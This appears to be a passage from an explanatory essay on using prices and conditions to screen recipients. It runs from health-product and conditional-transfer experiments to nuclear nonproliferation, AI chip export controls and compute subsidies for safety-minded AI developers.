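The higher prices that revealed this also deterred some households that would have used Clorin. J-PAL, a research centre that runs randomised trials, reports that total use fell as the price rose. Nearly 80% of households bought at 300 kwacha and about 50% at 800. Suppose that 45% of buyers at the lower price used the product and that this share rose by 3.5 percentage points for each extra 100 kwacha. Out of 100 households, 36 would then use it at the lower price and about 31 at the higher one, while the number of unused bottles would fall from 44 to about 19. For a product this cheap, saving 25 bottles does not seem worth leaving five households without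 treated water.

A household's willingness to pay for Clorin also reflects its uses for the product besides treating water. In separate interviews with 49 women who used Clorin, Ashraf and colleagues estimated that 38% of it went to other purposes, mainly washing clothes and cleaning toilets. The price may have worked as a test of interest in clean water because people who wanted a laundry product could buy ordinary bleach or detergent instead. If Clorin had been the best laundry product in Lusaka, the highest bidders might have wanted it only for laundry.

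The price also did not select for the households that needed Clorin most. Households with small children or a pregnant woman probably had the most to gain from clean water, but they were not willing to pay more for Clorin than other households were.

### Why the same test failed in Kenya

Cohen and Dupas (2010), in *Free Distribution or Cost-Sharing?*, used a similar design to study insecticide-treated bed nets, which protect pregnant women and their babies from malaria. They randomly assigned 16 prenatal clinics in western Kenya to charge zero, 10, 20 or 40 shillings for a net. The highest price, about 60 US cents, covered only a tenth of the cost. Four more clinics without nets served as a comparison. The researchers surveyed 545 women at the clinics and later visited 226 who had obtained a net to see whether it was hanging at home.

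Almost every woman took a net when it was free, but only about 41% bought one at 40 shillings. Women who paid for their nets were not clearly more likely to use them than women who got them free, and blood tests for anaemia, a common sign of malaria, did not show that the women who paid needed nets more.

Because some clinics gave nets away, Cohen and Dupas could see whether women who would not have paid 40 shillings used a net they got for free. Their results imply that about 95 of every 100 nets that the higher price kept women from getting would have been in use. The estimate is imprecise because so few women bought nets at that price, but the lower end of its 95% confidence interval is still 58.

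About three in ten women at the free clinics were not using a net at follow-up, so a better test would have had some women to exclude. But whether a woman had 40 shillings to spare on the day of her clinic visit probably had little to do with whether she would hang a net. Cohen and Dupas suspect that many women were short of cash or savings. *Reassessing Conditional Cash Transfer Programs* (Das, Do and Özler 2005) describes an earlier trial in western Kenya in which families given nets said they would have spent cash on food and clothing instead. The nets still reduced malaria, which suggests that a family can have more urgent uses for its money and still use a net once it has one.

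Clorin cost less than a net at its highest price, which may be why willingness to pay was more informative in Zambia. Cohen and Dupas's comparison of users is also too small to rule out a modest selection effect. But such an effect would not justify the fall in coverage, particularly as nets also protect neighbours when enough people use them.

Charging for the nets also gave clinic staff a reason to sell them to people who were not prenatal patients. Four of the 11 clinics that charged did so, while Cohen and Dupas found no such problem at the five that gave nets away. According to J-PAL, this experiment and others like it have helped persuade policymakers to reduce fees for preventive health products.

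### Bidding for a tree-planting contract in Malawi

In *Private Information and the Allocation of Land Use Subsidies in Malawi*, Kelsey Jack (2013) studied a three-year contract under which farmers planted 50 seedlings on half an acre of their land. This was closer to a conditional grant than the sale of Clorin or bed nets, whose buyers promised nothing in return. The World Agroforestry Centre ran the programme, supplied the seedlings and paid for each tree that inspectors found alive at four visits. A farmer whose trees all survived would earn 12,000 Malawian kwacha, about $86.

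Jack randomly divided 433 households between an auction and a lottery. In the auction, 228 households submitted sealed bids stating the lowest payment they would accept, and the 85 lowest bidders won contracts. All of them received the same price, set by the lowest losing bid, so nobody could earn more by bidding above their true minimum. Jack offered the other 205 households a contract at that same price, and a lottery chose 91 of those who accepted. Since both groups of winners had identical contracts, any difference in how they looked after their trees came from selection.

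After three years, auction winners had about five more living trees (33%) than lottery winners. Each contract had large fixed costs for training and inspection, so better survival reduced the cost per living tree from about $10.95 to $8.44. The statistical evidence is not strong. Across all four visits, auction winners averaged 3.9 more living trees, with a p-value of 0.098 after a correction for the small number of villages.

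The auction also seems to have predicted conduct that the contract did not reward. J-PAL's *Improving the Allocation of Land Use Subsidies Through Self-Selection in Malawi* reports that lottery winners were 20 percentage points more likely to clear land than households that lost the lottery, while auction winners were no more likely to do so. Clearing land partly defeats the purpose of a tree-planting programme. A giver hopes for this result when it uses a condition to find recipients it can trust without monitoring.

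But a farmer could bid low without particularly wanting trees. Farmers with spare land could accept a low payment, and would have had little need to clear more land. In Jack's data, patient farmers and those who spent a long time gathering firewood tended to bid lower, while better-educated farmers and those short of labour tended to bid higher. The bids therefore reflected both what farmers wanted and what they could easily do. This hardly mattered to the World Agroforestry Centre, which wanted living trees, but it would matter to a donor that needed to know how a recipient would behave once the recipient's circumstances changed.

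All but one of the 205 households given the fixed offer accepted it, so a donor could have learned almost nothing from acceptance about which farmers were suitable. In the auction, only 37% of households had bid low enough to win at the same price. Standard theory cannot explain so large a difference, and Jack leaves the question open. Bidders may have asked for more than they needed despite the rules, or people may have found it awkward to refuse an offer when their neighbours were accepting.

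Jack also simulated choosing farmers by characteristics measurable in a survey. Simple criteria, such as whether a household had planted trees before, did worse than the auction. A formula using every characteristic in the survey did better, but the organisation would have needed to run the programme first to learn how to weight them. The auction's advantage over survey data shrank between six months and three years, which suggests that farmers knew more about their near-term costs than their later ones. Even an honest and informative bid may therefore be a poor guide to a farmer's costs near the end of a long agreement.

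Auctions can also select people who would have complied without payment. If the programme had paid farmers to leave existing forest standing, those who never intended to cut it down could have made the lowest bids. These winners would have complied perfectly, but the payments would have saved no forest. A donor that wants to change behaviour has to avoid this outcome, whereas one that only wants to identify committed recipients might welcome it.

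### Asking for trouble instead of money

Since a price can exclude people who lack cash, a giver might ask for time or effort instead. Nichols and Zeckhauser's argument for such ordeals also applies to earnings. Amegashie, Ouattara and Strobl (2007) explain in *Moral Hazard and the Composition of Transfers* that a person may have to work less than they would like to stay below the income limit for a cash benefit. Suppose a government pays 30 to anyone who earns less than 50. Someone who could earn 55 gives up slightly more than 5 to qualify, while someone who could earn 100 would have to give up more than 50 to receive 30, so they do not.

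A screening condition still burdens the people the programme is meant to help. Das and colleagues cite an evaluation of Argentina's Plan Jefes y Jefas, which required participants to work. The programme reached the poor, but they gave up other earnings worth about a third of what it paid them.

Hanna, Alatas and colleagues tested an ordeal in 400 Indonesian villages, in an experiment published in 2016. In some villages, households had to apply for a cash transfer and pass an asset test. In others, officials enrolled households automatically using the same test. Recipients were substantially poorer in the villages where households had to apply. Making it harder to apply, for instance by increasing the distance to the registration site, did not improve the selection further.

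Their explanation is that most better-off households stayed away because they expected to fail the asset test. Even an easy trip to apply is hardly worth making for a small chance of success. A modest burden can therefore deter many of the people a heavy one would, provided applicants face a real check. It would deter far fewer if people expected everyone who turned up to be paid.

### When people cannot comply

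Conditional cash transfers pay poor families that meet conditions such as sending their children to school. Governments usually adopt the schooling condition to raise attendance, but it also determines which families get the money. Families may fail to meet it because they care little about education, or because they cannot manage without their children's wages.

Suppose a child can earn 15 a year, and the programme pays the family 10 if the child goes to school instead. Schooling then costs the family 5.

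| Family | Income, including the child's wages | Most it would give up for schooling | What it would have to give up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, values schooling highly | 40 | 10% of income | 12.5% | Fails the condition |
| Better off, values schooling highly | 100 | 10% of income | 5% | Meets the condition |
| Better off, values schooling less | 100 | 6% of income | 5% | Meets the condition |

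The programme pays a family that cares less about schooling than one it excludes. An official who sees only enrolment records would wrongly conclude that the paid family cares more.

*Conditioning Out the Poor?* (Anagol, Fujiwara and Navarrete, 2025) reanalyses data from randomised evaluations of five programmes to measure how often conditions exclude poor families. It compares eligible children who were enrolled in school with those who were not, based on their households' consumption before any payments began.

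| Programme | Eligible children not enrolled | Their households' average consumption, compared with enrolled children's | Average transfer as a share of consumption per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malawi | 36.8% | 25% lower | 25.2% |
| Morocco | 20.8% | 4–6% lower | 3.0% |
| Mexico | 19.7% | 4–6% lower | 18.4% |
| Tanzania | 15.6% | 4–6% lower | 6.2% |
| Nicaragua | 9.0% | 8% higher | 11.2% |

The programme in Malawi was for teenage girls who were already at school when it began, so all those who failed the condition had dropped out. The dropouts came from much poorer households than the girls who stayed. In Morocco, Mexico and Tanzania the gap was small. In Nicaragua the children who were not enrolled came from less poor households than those who were, though there were only 64 of them.

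Anagol and colleagues then compared the good each programme did with the good the same money would have done if spread over all eligible families without a condition. They gave more weight to an extra dollar for a poorer household and initially ignored the benefits of schooling. On this measure, Malawi's programme did only 67.5% as much good as unconditional payments would have done, while the other four did between 93% and 100% as much.

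The calculation assumes that programmes paid nothing for children who were not enrolled. Mexico's programme rarely enforced its conditions, so the true losses may be smaller. Schooling also has lasting benefits. When Anagol and colleagues added an estimate of these benefits, the conditional programmes did at least as well as unconditional ones everywhere except Malawi.

That second result depends on the condition sending more children to school, which is uncertain. Anagol and colleagues cite a review of 35 studies that found no significant difference in enrolment between conditional and unconditional transfers. Of three trials that compared the two directly, two found that conditional transfers had a 40% larger effect on enrolment and the third found no difference.

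Low consumption suggests but does not prove that some families could not comply, because poor parents may also expect less from schooling, perhaps wrongly. A government could learn more by making compliance easier for a random group, for example by paying more to families that depend on a child's wages. If many of them then enrolled their children and kept them at school, the original condition had been excluding families that valued education. The government could also give the resource to some people who would have failed the test, as Cohen and Dupas did. Without such evidence, a refusal or failure to comply is only a weak sign that somebody does not care.

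### From households to governments and firms

In these experiments, a cost predicted follow-through best when all recipients could afford it and wanted the resource mainly for the use the giver intended. Charging a few hundred kwacha for Clorin came fairly close to meeting both conditions. Governments are harder to compare because they differ far more in wealth and skill, and because money, unlike a bottle of chlorine, is useful for nearly everything.

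Governments and firms also consist of many people, so an organisation may not follow through even if the person who signs is sincere. Ashraf and colleagues interviewed the women who ran each household because they were usually involved in buying Clorin and put it in the water themselves. A finance minister, however, may sign an agreement that depends on thousands of teachers and local officials, and a company's executives may accept a condition without managing the engineers who have to meet it.

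The recipients in these experiments also had little reason to change their behavior to impress observers. In Kenya, neither the women nor the clinic staff knew that anyone would check whether the nets were hanging. A government that receives a large grant expects inspections and has time to prepare for them, so its conduct during one is weaker evidence of what it does the rest of the time.

Research on governments has to rely on less direct evidence. Amegashie and colleagues modelled a donor that cannot tell whether a country's leader is honest and restricts aid to limit theft. They found that international agencies restricted a smaller share of the aid they gave to better-governed countries. The pattern was weak among individual donor countries, which may restrict aid partly to help their own exporters. These findings concern how donors choose restrictions and do not show whether the restrictions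 kept dishonest leaders away.

A donor could more realistically randomise terms across towns or small firms than across countries, which are too few and would compare the terms they were offered. Suppose a development bank offered 400 towns a grant on condition that they spend a certain amount on schools, and then released 50 of the towns that accepted, chosen at random, from the condition. If the released towns spent less on schools than those still bound, the difference would be the incentive effect. The bank would have to keep its plan secret and could not repeat it often, because once towns expected releases, those with no interest in schools would accept the grant in the hope of being released.

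Firms pose a further problem because competition rewards low costs. If a government auctions a scarce permit that comes with safety rules, a company that intends to ignore the rules can expect higher profits than a careful rival and can therefore bid more. The permit may then go to the company least likely to follow the rules. Jack's auction had much less of this problem because it paid farmers only for trees that inspectors had counted.

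## Access to AI chips on conditions set by governments

Jack's tree-planting contracts worked partly because inspectors could count the trees, and governments that want to attach conditions to AI development can count chips in the same way. Training and running AI models takes computing power, or compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips. The companies that build the most capable models install these chips in huge, visible data centres. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that by 2030 a single training run could need tens of millions of chips and as much electricity as a city of a million people.

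Few companies can supply these chips. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes 90% of the advanced ones, and that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Sensitive nuclear equipment is easier to get from another supplier, since Belfield counts at least six manufacturers for each item on the international control list. Chips also go out of date quickly, so a government that can't recover one shipment can still exert pressure by withholding the next.

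This leverage lasts only while better AI requires more compute. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms reduced the need for chips, or if developers could spread training across many small sites.

### Nuclear technology for states that renounced weapons

The usual model for conditional access to chips is nuclear power. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that countries share civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed in 1957. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted IAEA inspections in return for access to civilian technology.

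A state that wants a bomb gives up more by signing a nonproliferation treaty than a peaceful state does, which should help to distinguish the two. But civilian nuclear technology may also be worth more to the state that wants a bomb, because it trains scientists and can produce material for weapons. Suppose a reactor is worth 10 to a peaceful state and 25 to one that wants a bomb, and each unit of inspection reduces that value by 4 for the peaceful state and 8 for the other. The peaceful state will accept up to 2.5 units and the other about 3.1, so stricter inspections would drive away the peaceful state first.

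In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. India, for example, promised to use a Canadian-supplied reactor peacefully, then used it to make the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test.

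Fuhrmann argues that aid makes a weapons programme cheaper and so tempts leaders who might not otherwise have started one. This would be a harmful incentive effect. Selection could produce the same pattern if governments that already wanted a bomb were more eager to sign agreements. Many of the agreements predate the treaty, and India never joined it, so the data are only a partial test of aid given in return for renouncing weapons.

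Other researchers dispute how dangerous civilian help is. Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, emphasises a narrower kind of assistance, such as plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Such programmes increase a country's technical capacity, but they also make a secret weapons project easier to detect and give the country more to lose from sanctions.

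Miller's argument is the better case for conditional supply. A country that depends on foreign fuel and parts has a reason to keep its promises whatever its intentions, so the supplier gains influence over the country's behaviour even when its acceptance of the conditions reveals little. Inspectors still have to find violations, though. Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and ran a secret weapons programme that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War.

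### Chips as a reward for regulating AI

O'Keefe's proposal, also called Chips for Peace, asks member states for three commitments. They would regulate frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, to prevent catastrophes such as an AI-assisted biological attack. They would share the benefits of safe AI, especially with states that would otherwise miss out. They would also use tools such as chip export controls to stop non-members from undercutting the first two commitments. The shared benefits, which might include cash, subsidised access to AI models or dedicated computing capacity, would compensate members for the burden of regulation. Members that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips.

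Belfield makes chips the main reward. Under his "Secure Chips Agreement", participating countries would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to states that complied with the safeguards of a new International AI Agency. The agreement could start with the US, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which control production. A state that did not comply could resume imports once it did.

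A government's acceptance would be much stronger evidence of commitment to AI safety if its country has a leading AI developer. Suppose access to chips is worth 12 units. A country with no frontier developer has almost nothing to regulate, so the burden of accepting might be 1 unit whether or not its government cares about AI safety, and every such country would sign. In a country with a leading developer, the same rules might impose a burden of 10 units on a committed government and 15 on an uncommitted one, so only the committed one would sign. But the countries with leading developers are mainly the US, which controls much of the chip supply, and China, which is trying to build its own supply.

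The test would be most informative for countries that can afford large data centres but must import the chips. Belfield names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large importers that might resent the agreement. He also expects critics to object, as they do to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that it unfairly divides states into those allowed to have a dangerous technology and those that are not. A government could refuse to join for that reason and still care a great deal about safety.

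Compliance would also be hard to judge. Inspectors can easily check that a country has passed a safety law, but enforcement is harder to observe, like the unmonitored spending in the aid models. O'Keefe worries that governments might be lenient with their own leading companies and would find it even harder to regulate AI they were developing for national security.

### If recipients keep the chips and break the rules

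O'Keefe warns that a state might leave the agreement and keep what it had received, including chips and model weights (the learned numbers that make a trained model work). The state would then be better equipped to build the systems the agreement was meant to prevent.

One answer is to supply chips in stages. Suppose a year's supply is worth 4 to a state, and a committed state loses 2 a year by following the safety rules while an uncommitted one loses 5. If the supplier sends three years' worth at once, even the committed state gains more by ignoring the rules (12) than by following them (6). If the supplier sends one year's worth at a time and stops after a violation, the committed state has a reason to comply as long as it expects supplies to continue for several years. The uncommitted state still signs, takes the first shipment and gains 4 by ignoring the rules. To deter it, the supplier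 could require a year of compliance before sending anything, because the state would then lose 5 to get chips worth 4.

Supplying chips in stages works poorly when a state expects to make its own soon or can buy them from someone else. Such a state would have little to lose by accepting one last delivery and then breaking the rules.

Checks built into the chips could help with this. Belfield describes three that might become standard:

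- Location verification sends a coded message to a chip and times the reply. The chip can delay its answer but can't make it arrive sooner than the distance allows, so the check shows that the chip is no further away than a certain distance.
- Networking limits restrict how fast chips can exchange data, which makes it hard to combine them into a cluster large enough to train a frontier model.
- Remote enforcement requires the chip to receive a signed digital certificate at intervals. Without one it slows down or stops working.

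If the supplier in the example could disable the chips three months after a violation, the first shipment would be worth about 1 to the uncommitted state instead of 4. Even a modest initial burden, such as preparing for inspections, might then deter that state.

These checks have weaknesses. In 2024, O'Keefe wrote that nobody yet knew how well such mechanisms would withstand well-resourced adversaries. A location check shows where a chip is but not who is using it, and a company can use a rented chip from another continent. Remote enforcement could also put off committed states, since a government that fully supports AI safety may not want its hospitals to run on chips that a foreign government can switch off.

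### What US rules have asked of recipients

Neither proposal has become an international agreement. The US has set its own conditions, mostly to keep advanced chips away from China. An uncommitted recipient here is one willing to resell chips to banned buyers or let them use the chips remotely.

| Rule | What the recipient must do | What an uncommitted recipient pays to comply or evade | Trait screened |
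|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 (never enforced) | To exceed the caps, governments promise to protect chips and companies meet security standards | Complying means giving up banned customers; evading means splitting orders among shell companies | Security, plus political alignment for the most favoured countries |
| Sales to China, January 2026 | Buyers check their users and block unauthorised remote access | Little, if the US cannot see who uses the chips | Security |
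| UAE rule, July 2026 | Two Emirati companies become US companies or apply again | Loss of independence, and of customers who want to avoid US law | Political alignment and ownership |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Data centres show who their customers are, and need a licence for large-scale service to Chinese companies | Complying means losing Chinese business; evading means hiding who owns the customer | Security |

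None of these conditions asks whether a country regulates dangerous AI, as O'Keefe and Belfield would.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs most US export controls. The rule divided countries into three groups. Companies based in the US and 18 close partners, such as Japan and the United Kingdom, could buy advanced chips for use in those places without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain restrictions. China and other countries under US arms embargoes stayed under the existing near-ban. The remaining countries faced limits on the quantity of chips they could receive.

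To be a favoured partner, a country needed a government with measures to stop chips leaking to others, and companies likely to use AI in ways that served the common interests of the US and its allies. The Bureau judged this itself, so a country's place on the list showed what Washington thought of it but revealed nothing new about what the country wanted.

The middle group faced something closer to screening, because a recipient could accept more conditions to get more chips. The Bureau measured quantities in total processing performance, but *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) converts the limits into numbers of Nvidia H100s, then a standard AI chip. A company could buy about 1,700 a year without a licence. Each country could import about 50,000 through ordinary licences between 2025 and 2027, and its government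 could double that by giving the US assurances about protecting the chips. A company that passed an intensive security review could install far more, up to a limit in each country that rose from about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to about 320,000 in 2027.

The Bureau set that last ceiling about a year behind what it expected the most advanced models to need. The ceiling prevented an untrustworthy company approved by mistake from building a frontier cluster in any single country of the middle group, but it also prevented trustworthy companies from building one there.

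The higher quotas were worth more to some countries than to others. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy expected India to reach its cap quickly, whereas 50,000 chips would have covered much of the commercial demand in most countries. A small country would have gained almost nothing from a doubled quota, so its failure to offer assurances would have been weak evidence that it didn't care about security. The rule also described no way for a middle-group country to join the favoured partners.

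The exemption for small orders was probably the weakest part of the screen. A buyer that set up 20 shell companies could in principle have acquired 34,000 chips a year without applying for a licence. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy pointed out this problem and recommended cutting the allowance to about 300 chips per company. That would have caught more evaders, but more universities and small firms would also have needed licences.

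We don't know how recipients would have responded to the rule, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce it. The government did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

Before the repeal, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warned that controls on a few suspect countries would push smuggling elsewhere. The US had tightened controls on the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, partly because it feared chips would leak to China, and smuggling then appeared in Southeast Asia. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy suggested that India or Latin America might be next. In November 2026, the Bureau added Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries to those it considers at higher risk of diversion.

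### The UAE and the demand to "become a US company"

After dropping the Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration negotiated with individual countries. It reached an AI agreement with the UAE in May 2025. That November, the Commerce Department let the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

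The UAE got much better terms in July 2026. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, can receive advanced chips without a licence. So can G42 and its cloud division Core42. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) lists eight US companies that also can, including Microsoft and OpenAI. Other companies in the UAE still need a licence or the Bureau's approval.

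The rule gives security as one reason and mentions that a US export control officer works with the Emirati authorities. It also cites the UAE's support in the war against Iran and its investment of more than $1 trillion in the US. The support and investment show that the UAE is a useful ally, but they are much weaker evidence that it will keep chips from Chinese users. A government may side with the US against Iran for its own safety and still want Chinese business. According to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*, earlier administrations refused similar requests because they feared leaks to China.

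G42 and Core42 keep their status only until 6 April 2027, unless they become US companies or the Bureau approves them again. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that export control specialists had never seen such a condition and did not know what would satisfy it. G42 might only have to incorporate in a US state, or it might have to sell a majority stake to a US company.

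Incorporation would be easy for any company, whatever its intentions, so it would reveal very little. A sale would be harder, but it could be just as hard for a loyal company as for a disloyal one. G42 sells "sovereign AI", which lets governments in the Middle East and Africa use its data centres while keeping legal control of their data. US authorities with a warrant can obtain data that US companies hold anywhere in the world. The political scientist Andrew Leber told EnterpriseAM that US ownership would "fatally compromise" the sales pitch. G42 might therefore refuse a sale to keep these customers, even if it has no intention of helping China.

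A sale could still protect the chips, since US owners and US courts would have more power over the company. The US could want this incentive effect regardless of what it learned from G42's decision to accept or refuse.

The other route, a new application, looks more useful as a screen. The Bureau says it will judge applicants case by case, partly on their record and their ability to comply. An expiry date also works like staged supply, because G42 has to behave well to get approval next time. But EnterpriseAM suggests that the US might use renewals to bargain over Emirati investment. If investment could secure approval, the condition would mostly identify companies backed by rich governments.

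The threat to end G42's access may not be fully credible either. Microsoft has invested in G42, and the UAE has put money into US developers including OpenAI and Anthropic. Like the World Bank officials who kept paying for failed reforms, US officials might find that stopping supplies would hurt their own side.

### Chinese companies that rent chips abroad

Since January 2026, Chinese companies have had a legal route to some advanced chips. The US replaced its presumption against certain sales to China with case-by-case review in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Under the conditions listed in the Federal Register (2026), shipments of a product to China and Macau cannot exceed half of what the seller ships to US customers, an independent laboratory must test the chips before export, and the buyer must keep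 unauthorised users from accessing them remotely. Only the last condition applies to the buyer, and US officials would struggle to check compliance inside China. The cap on quantity is probably more effective, because it limits the damage regardless of who the buyer is.

Chinese companies could rent time in other countries' data centres on chips they couldn't buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as data centres there served Chinese customers. The chips never had to enter China, so checks on their location would have found nothing wrong.

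The rule in force since 19 November 2026 aims to close this route. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than 12 million TPP of compute to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries. That threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), and is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let a company buy without a licence. The rule also covers chips already in place if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). It exempts systems that only recommend products or content.

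Exporters must ask data centres who their customers are and who owns them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that if a data centre won't provide enough information, the exporter is presumed to know of a violation. This can separate honest data centres from dishonest ones. A data centre with no Chinese customers can usually prove it easily by opening its records, so exporters have good reason to suspect one that refuses. But the presumption also applies when an honest data centre can't answer, for instance because local privacy law or a contract forbids it.

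How much a data centre loses by complying depends on what other customers it can find. Suppose one earns 10 a year from a Chinese company and could earn 7 by renting the same chips to someone else, so complying costs it 3. If getting caught would cost it 30 in lost chip supplies, it gains by cheating only if the chance of detection is below 10%. A data centre that could earn only 2 from other customers loses 8 by complying, so it gains by cheating if the chance of detection is below about 27%. The data centre with better alternatives will look more trustworthy, though both owners may care equally little about US security.

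Evasion has become harder but is still possible. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that work as one, and the rule covers intermediaries that train models for Chinese companies. The rule still seems to let a Chinese company rent 700 H100s from each of ten separate data centres. The company could use them to run existing models, although it would struggle to combine them to train a large one. A company could also hide its Chinese owners behind a chain of other companies. An uncommitted data centre or its customer could pass the test this way, but would have to pay to hide the owners well.

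The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, wherever the final user is based. Recipients with a US headquarters or US parent are exempt if their suppliers report to the Bureau every month. In Spence's terms, a US parent is closer to an index than a signal, since most companies cannot easily change it. The Bureau can learn from it which courts have jurisdiction over a company, but little about what the company wants. The exemption also excludes local firms that would have followed every rule.

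Governments in the five countries can improve their companies' chances. According to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*, the Bureau will consider how effective a country's export controls are and how well it cooperates on enforcement. Shortly before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said the country's data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. The announcement could reflect a real concern about smuggling or a wish to keep receiving chips. What Malaysia does when disclosures reveal a large Chinese customer will be better evidence of its motive.

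In early December 2026 it is too soon to know whom the rule will deter. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, and the public can comment until 19 January. WilmerHale questions whether the Bureau has the legal authority for the whole rule. The Bureau used to advise that its regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service, and Congress has not passed a bill that would have extended them to remote access. A data centre that expects a court to strike the rule down has less reason to give up its Chinese customers now.

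The Bureau's published criteria give governments credit only for export controls and help with enforcement, so if Brazil wanted more chips, it would do better to tighten its customs checks than to pass a strict AI safety law.

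## Compute for developers who say they care about safety

US chip rules are based on where chips go and who uses them, not on how carefully those users develop AI. A government, cloud company or charity that cares about safety could offer cheap compute to frontier developers that take safety seriously, but every developer would claim to. The offer can also backfire even when the giver knows which developers are sincere, because cheap compute for one developer changes how its rivals behave.

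### Subsidising a developer known to be careful

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled a race between developers. Each buys compute at a price r and divides it between performance and safety. Compute spent on performance, X_p, produces performance p, and compute spent on safety, X_s, produces safety s:

p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive the developer is at each task, and α and β measure how fast the results grow with compute. The exponent θ measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance rises.

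A developer's chance of winning the race, q, is its share of all the developers' performance. Its safety, s, is the odds that it does not cause a disaster, so s = 4 means an 80% chance that it doesn't. In the main version, any developer can cause a disaster, so with two developers at 80% each, the chance of avoiding one, σ, is 64%. The winner gets a prize worth 1 if there is no disaster. Otherwise, nobody gets the prize and each developer loses d.

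Jensen and colleagues solved the model numerically for many parameter values, so their results are observed patterns rather than theorems. When developers are identical and all pay the same price, a higher price makes disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, which makes the threshold 1. If a price rise leads every developer to halve both kinds of spending and θ is 1.5, each developer's chance of causing no disaster rises from 80% to 83%, because the loss of performance makes systems easier to protect. If θ is 0.5, the chance falls from 80% to 77%. Developers also change how they split their compute, but the threshold stays the same.

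A giver that can charge developers different prices can make disaster as unlikely as it wants by giving one of them a large enough subsidy. Rivals can no longer compete, so the favoured developer can stop worrying about performance and spend on safety. It does not have to be the most careful developer, as long as it would lose something in a disaster. But the giver has to be willing to hand one company an unbeatable lead, and a smaller subsidy can increase the danger. The result also depends on the prize being fixed, since a developer that wants more capable AI for its own sake would keep pushing performance after its rivals had fallen behind.

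Most givers could afford only a moderate subsidy, and it seems natural to give this to the more careful developer. The model shows why this can be a mistake. A developer's payoff rearranges to

σ(q + d) − d − r(X_s + X_p)

so q + d is what it has at stake in avoiding a disaster. Suppose d is 1 for a careful developer and 0.2 for a careless one, and a subsidy raises the recipient's chance of winning from 50% to 70%. (These numbers are illustrative.)

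| Who gets the subsidy | Careful developer's stake | Careless developer's stake |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| The careful developer | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| The careless developer | 1.3 | 0.9 |

Subsidising the careful developer raises its stake by 13% but lowers the careless developer's by 29%. The careless developer then has less to lose and needs to cut corners to catch up. The careful developer's extra spending on safety may not make up for this, because either developer can cause the disaster. Jensen and colleagues found cases in which subsidising the careless developer was safer no matter how large θ was, and others in which subsidising the careful developer was better when θ was high.

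They get a more reassuring result when they instead define the more careful developer as the one that believes safety is more expensive to achieve (a lower A). In their example, one developer correctly believes that A is 10 and the other believes it is higher. If the second developer's estimate is far too high, halving the first's compute price is safer than halving the second's. If the estimate is only somewhat too high, halving the second's price can be safer. The reassuring result also requires that only the winner of the race can cause a disaster.

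A developer's belief about how hard safety is doesn't show how much it wants safety. One company may know that safety is hard and not care, while another cares a great deal but wrongly thinks its methods already work. Only the second is committed in the sense used here, yet a measure based on this belief would rate it as less safety-conscious. The giver should also treat the two differently, because evidence might correct a mistaken belief but is unlikely to change what a company values.

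### Who wants cheap compute most

When the giver cannot see who is committed, a condition works only if committed developers have the higher ratio of value to cost. With compute, the less committed developers may have the higher ratio. Suppose extra compute would raise a developer's chance of winning by 10 percentage points. A developer that puts the chance of avoiding disaster at 95% values this at 0.095 of the prize, while one that puts it at 60% values it at 0.06. If the condition costs each of them 0.08, the optimist accepts and the worried developer refuses. Making the condition strict enough to exclude the optimist would leave the giver with no recipients.

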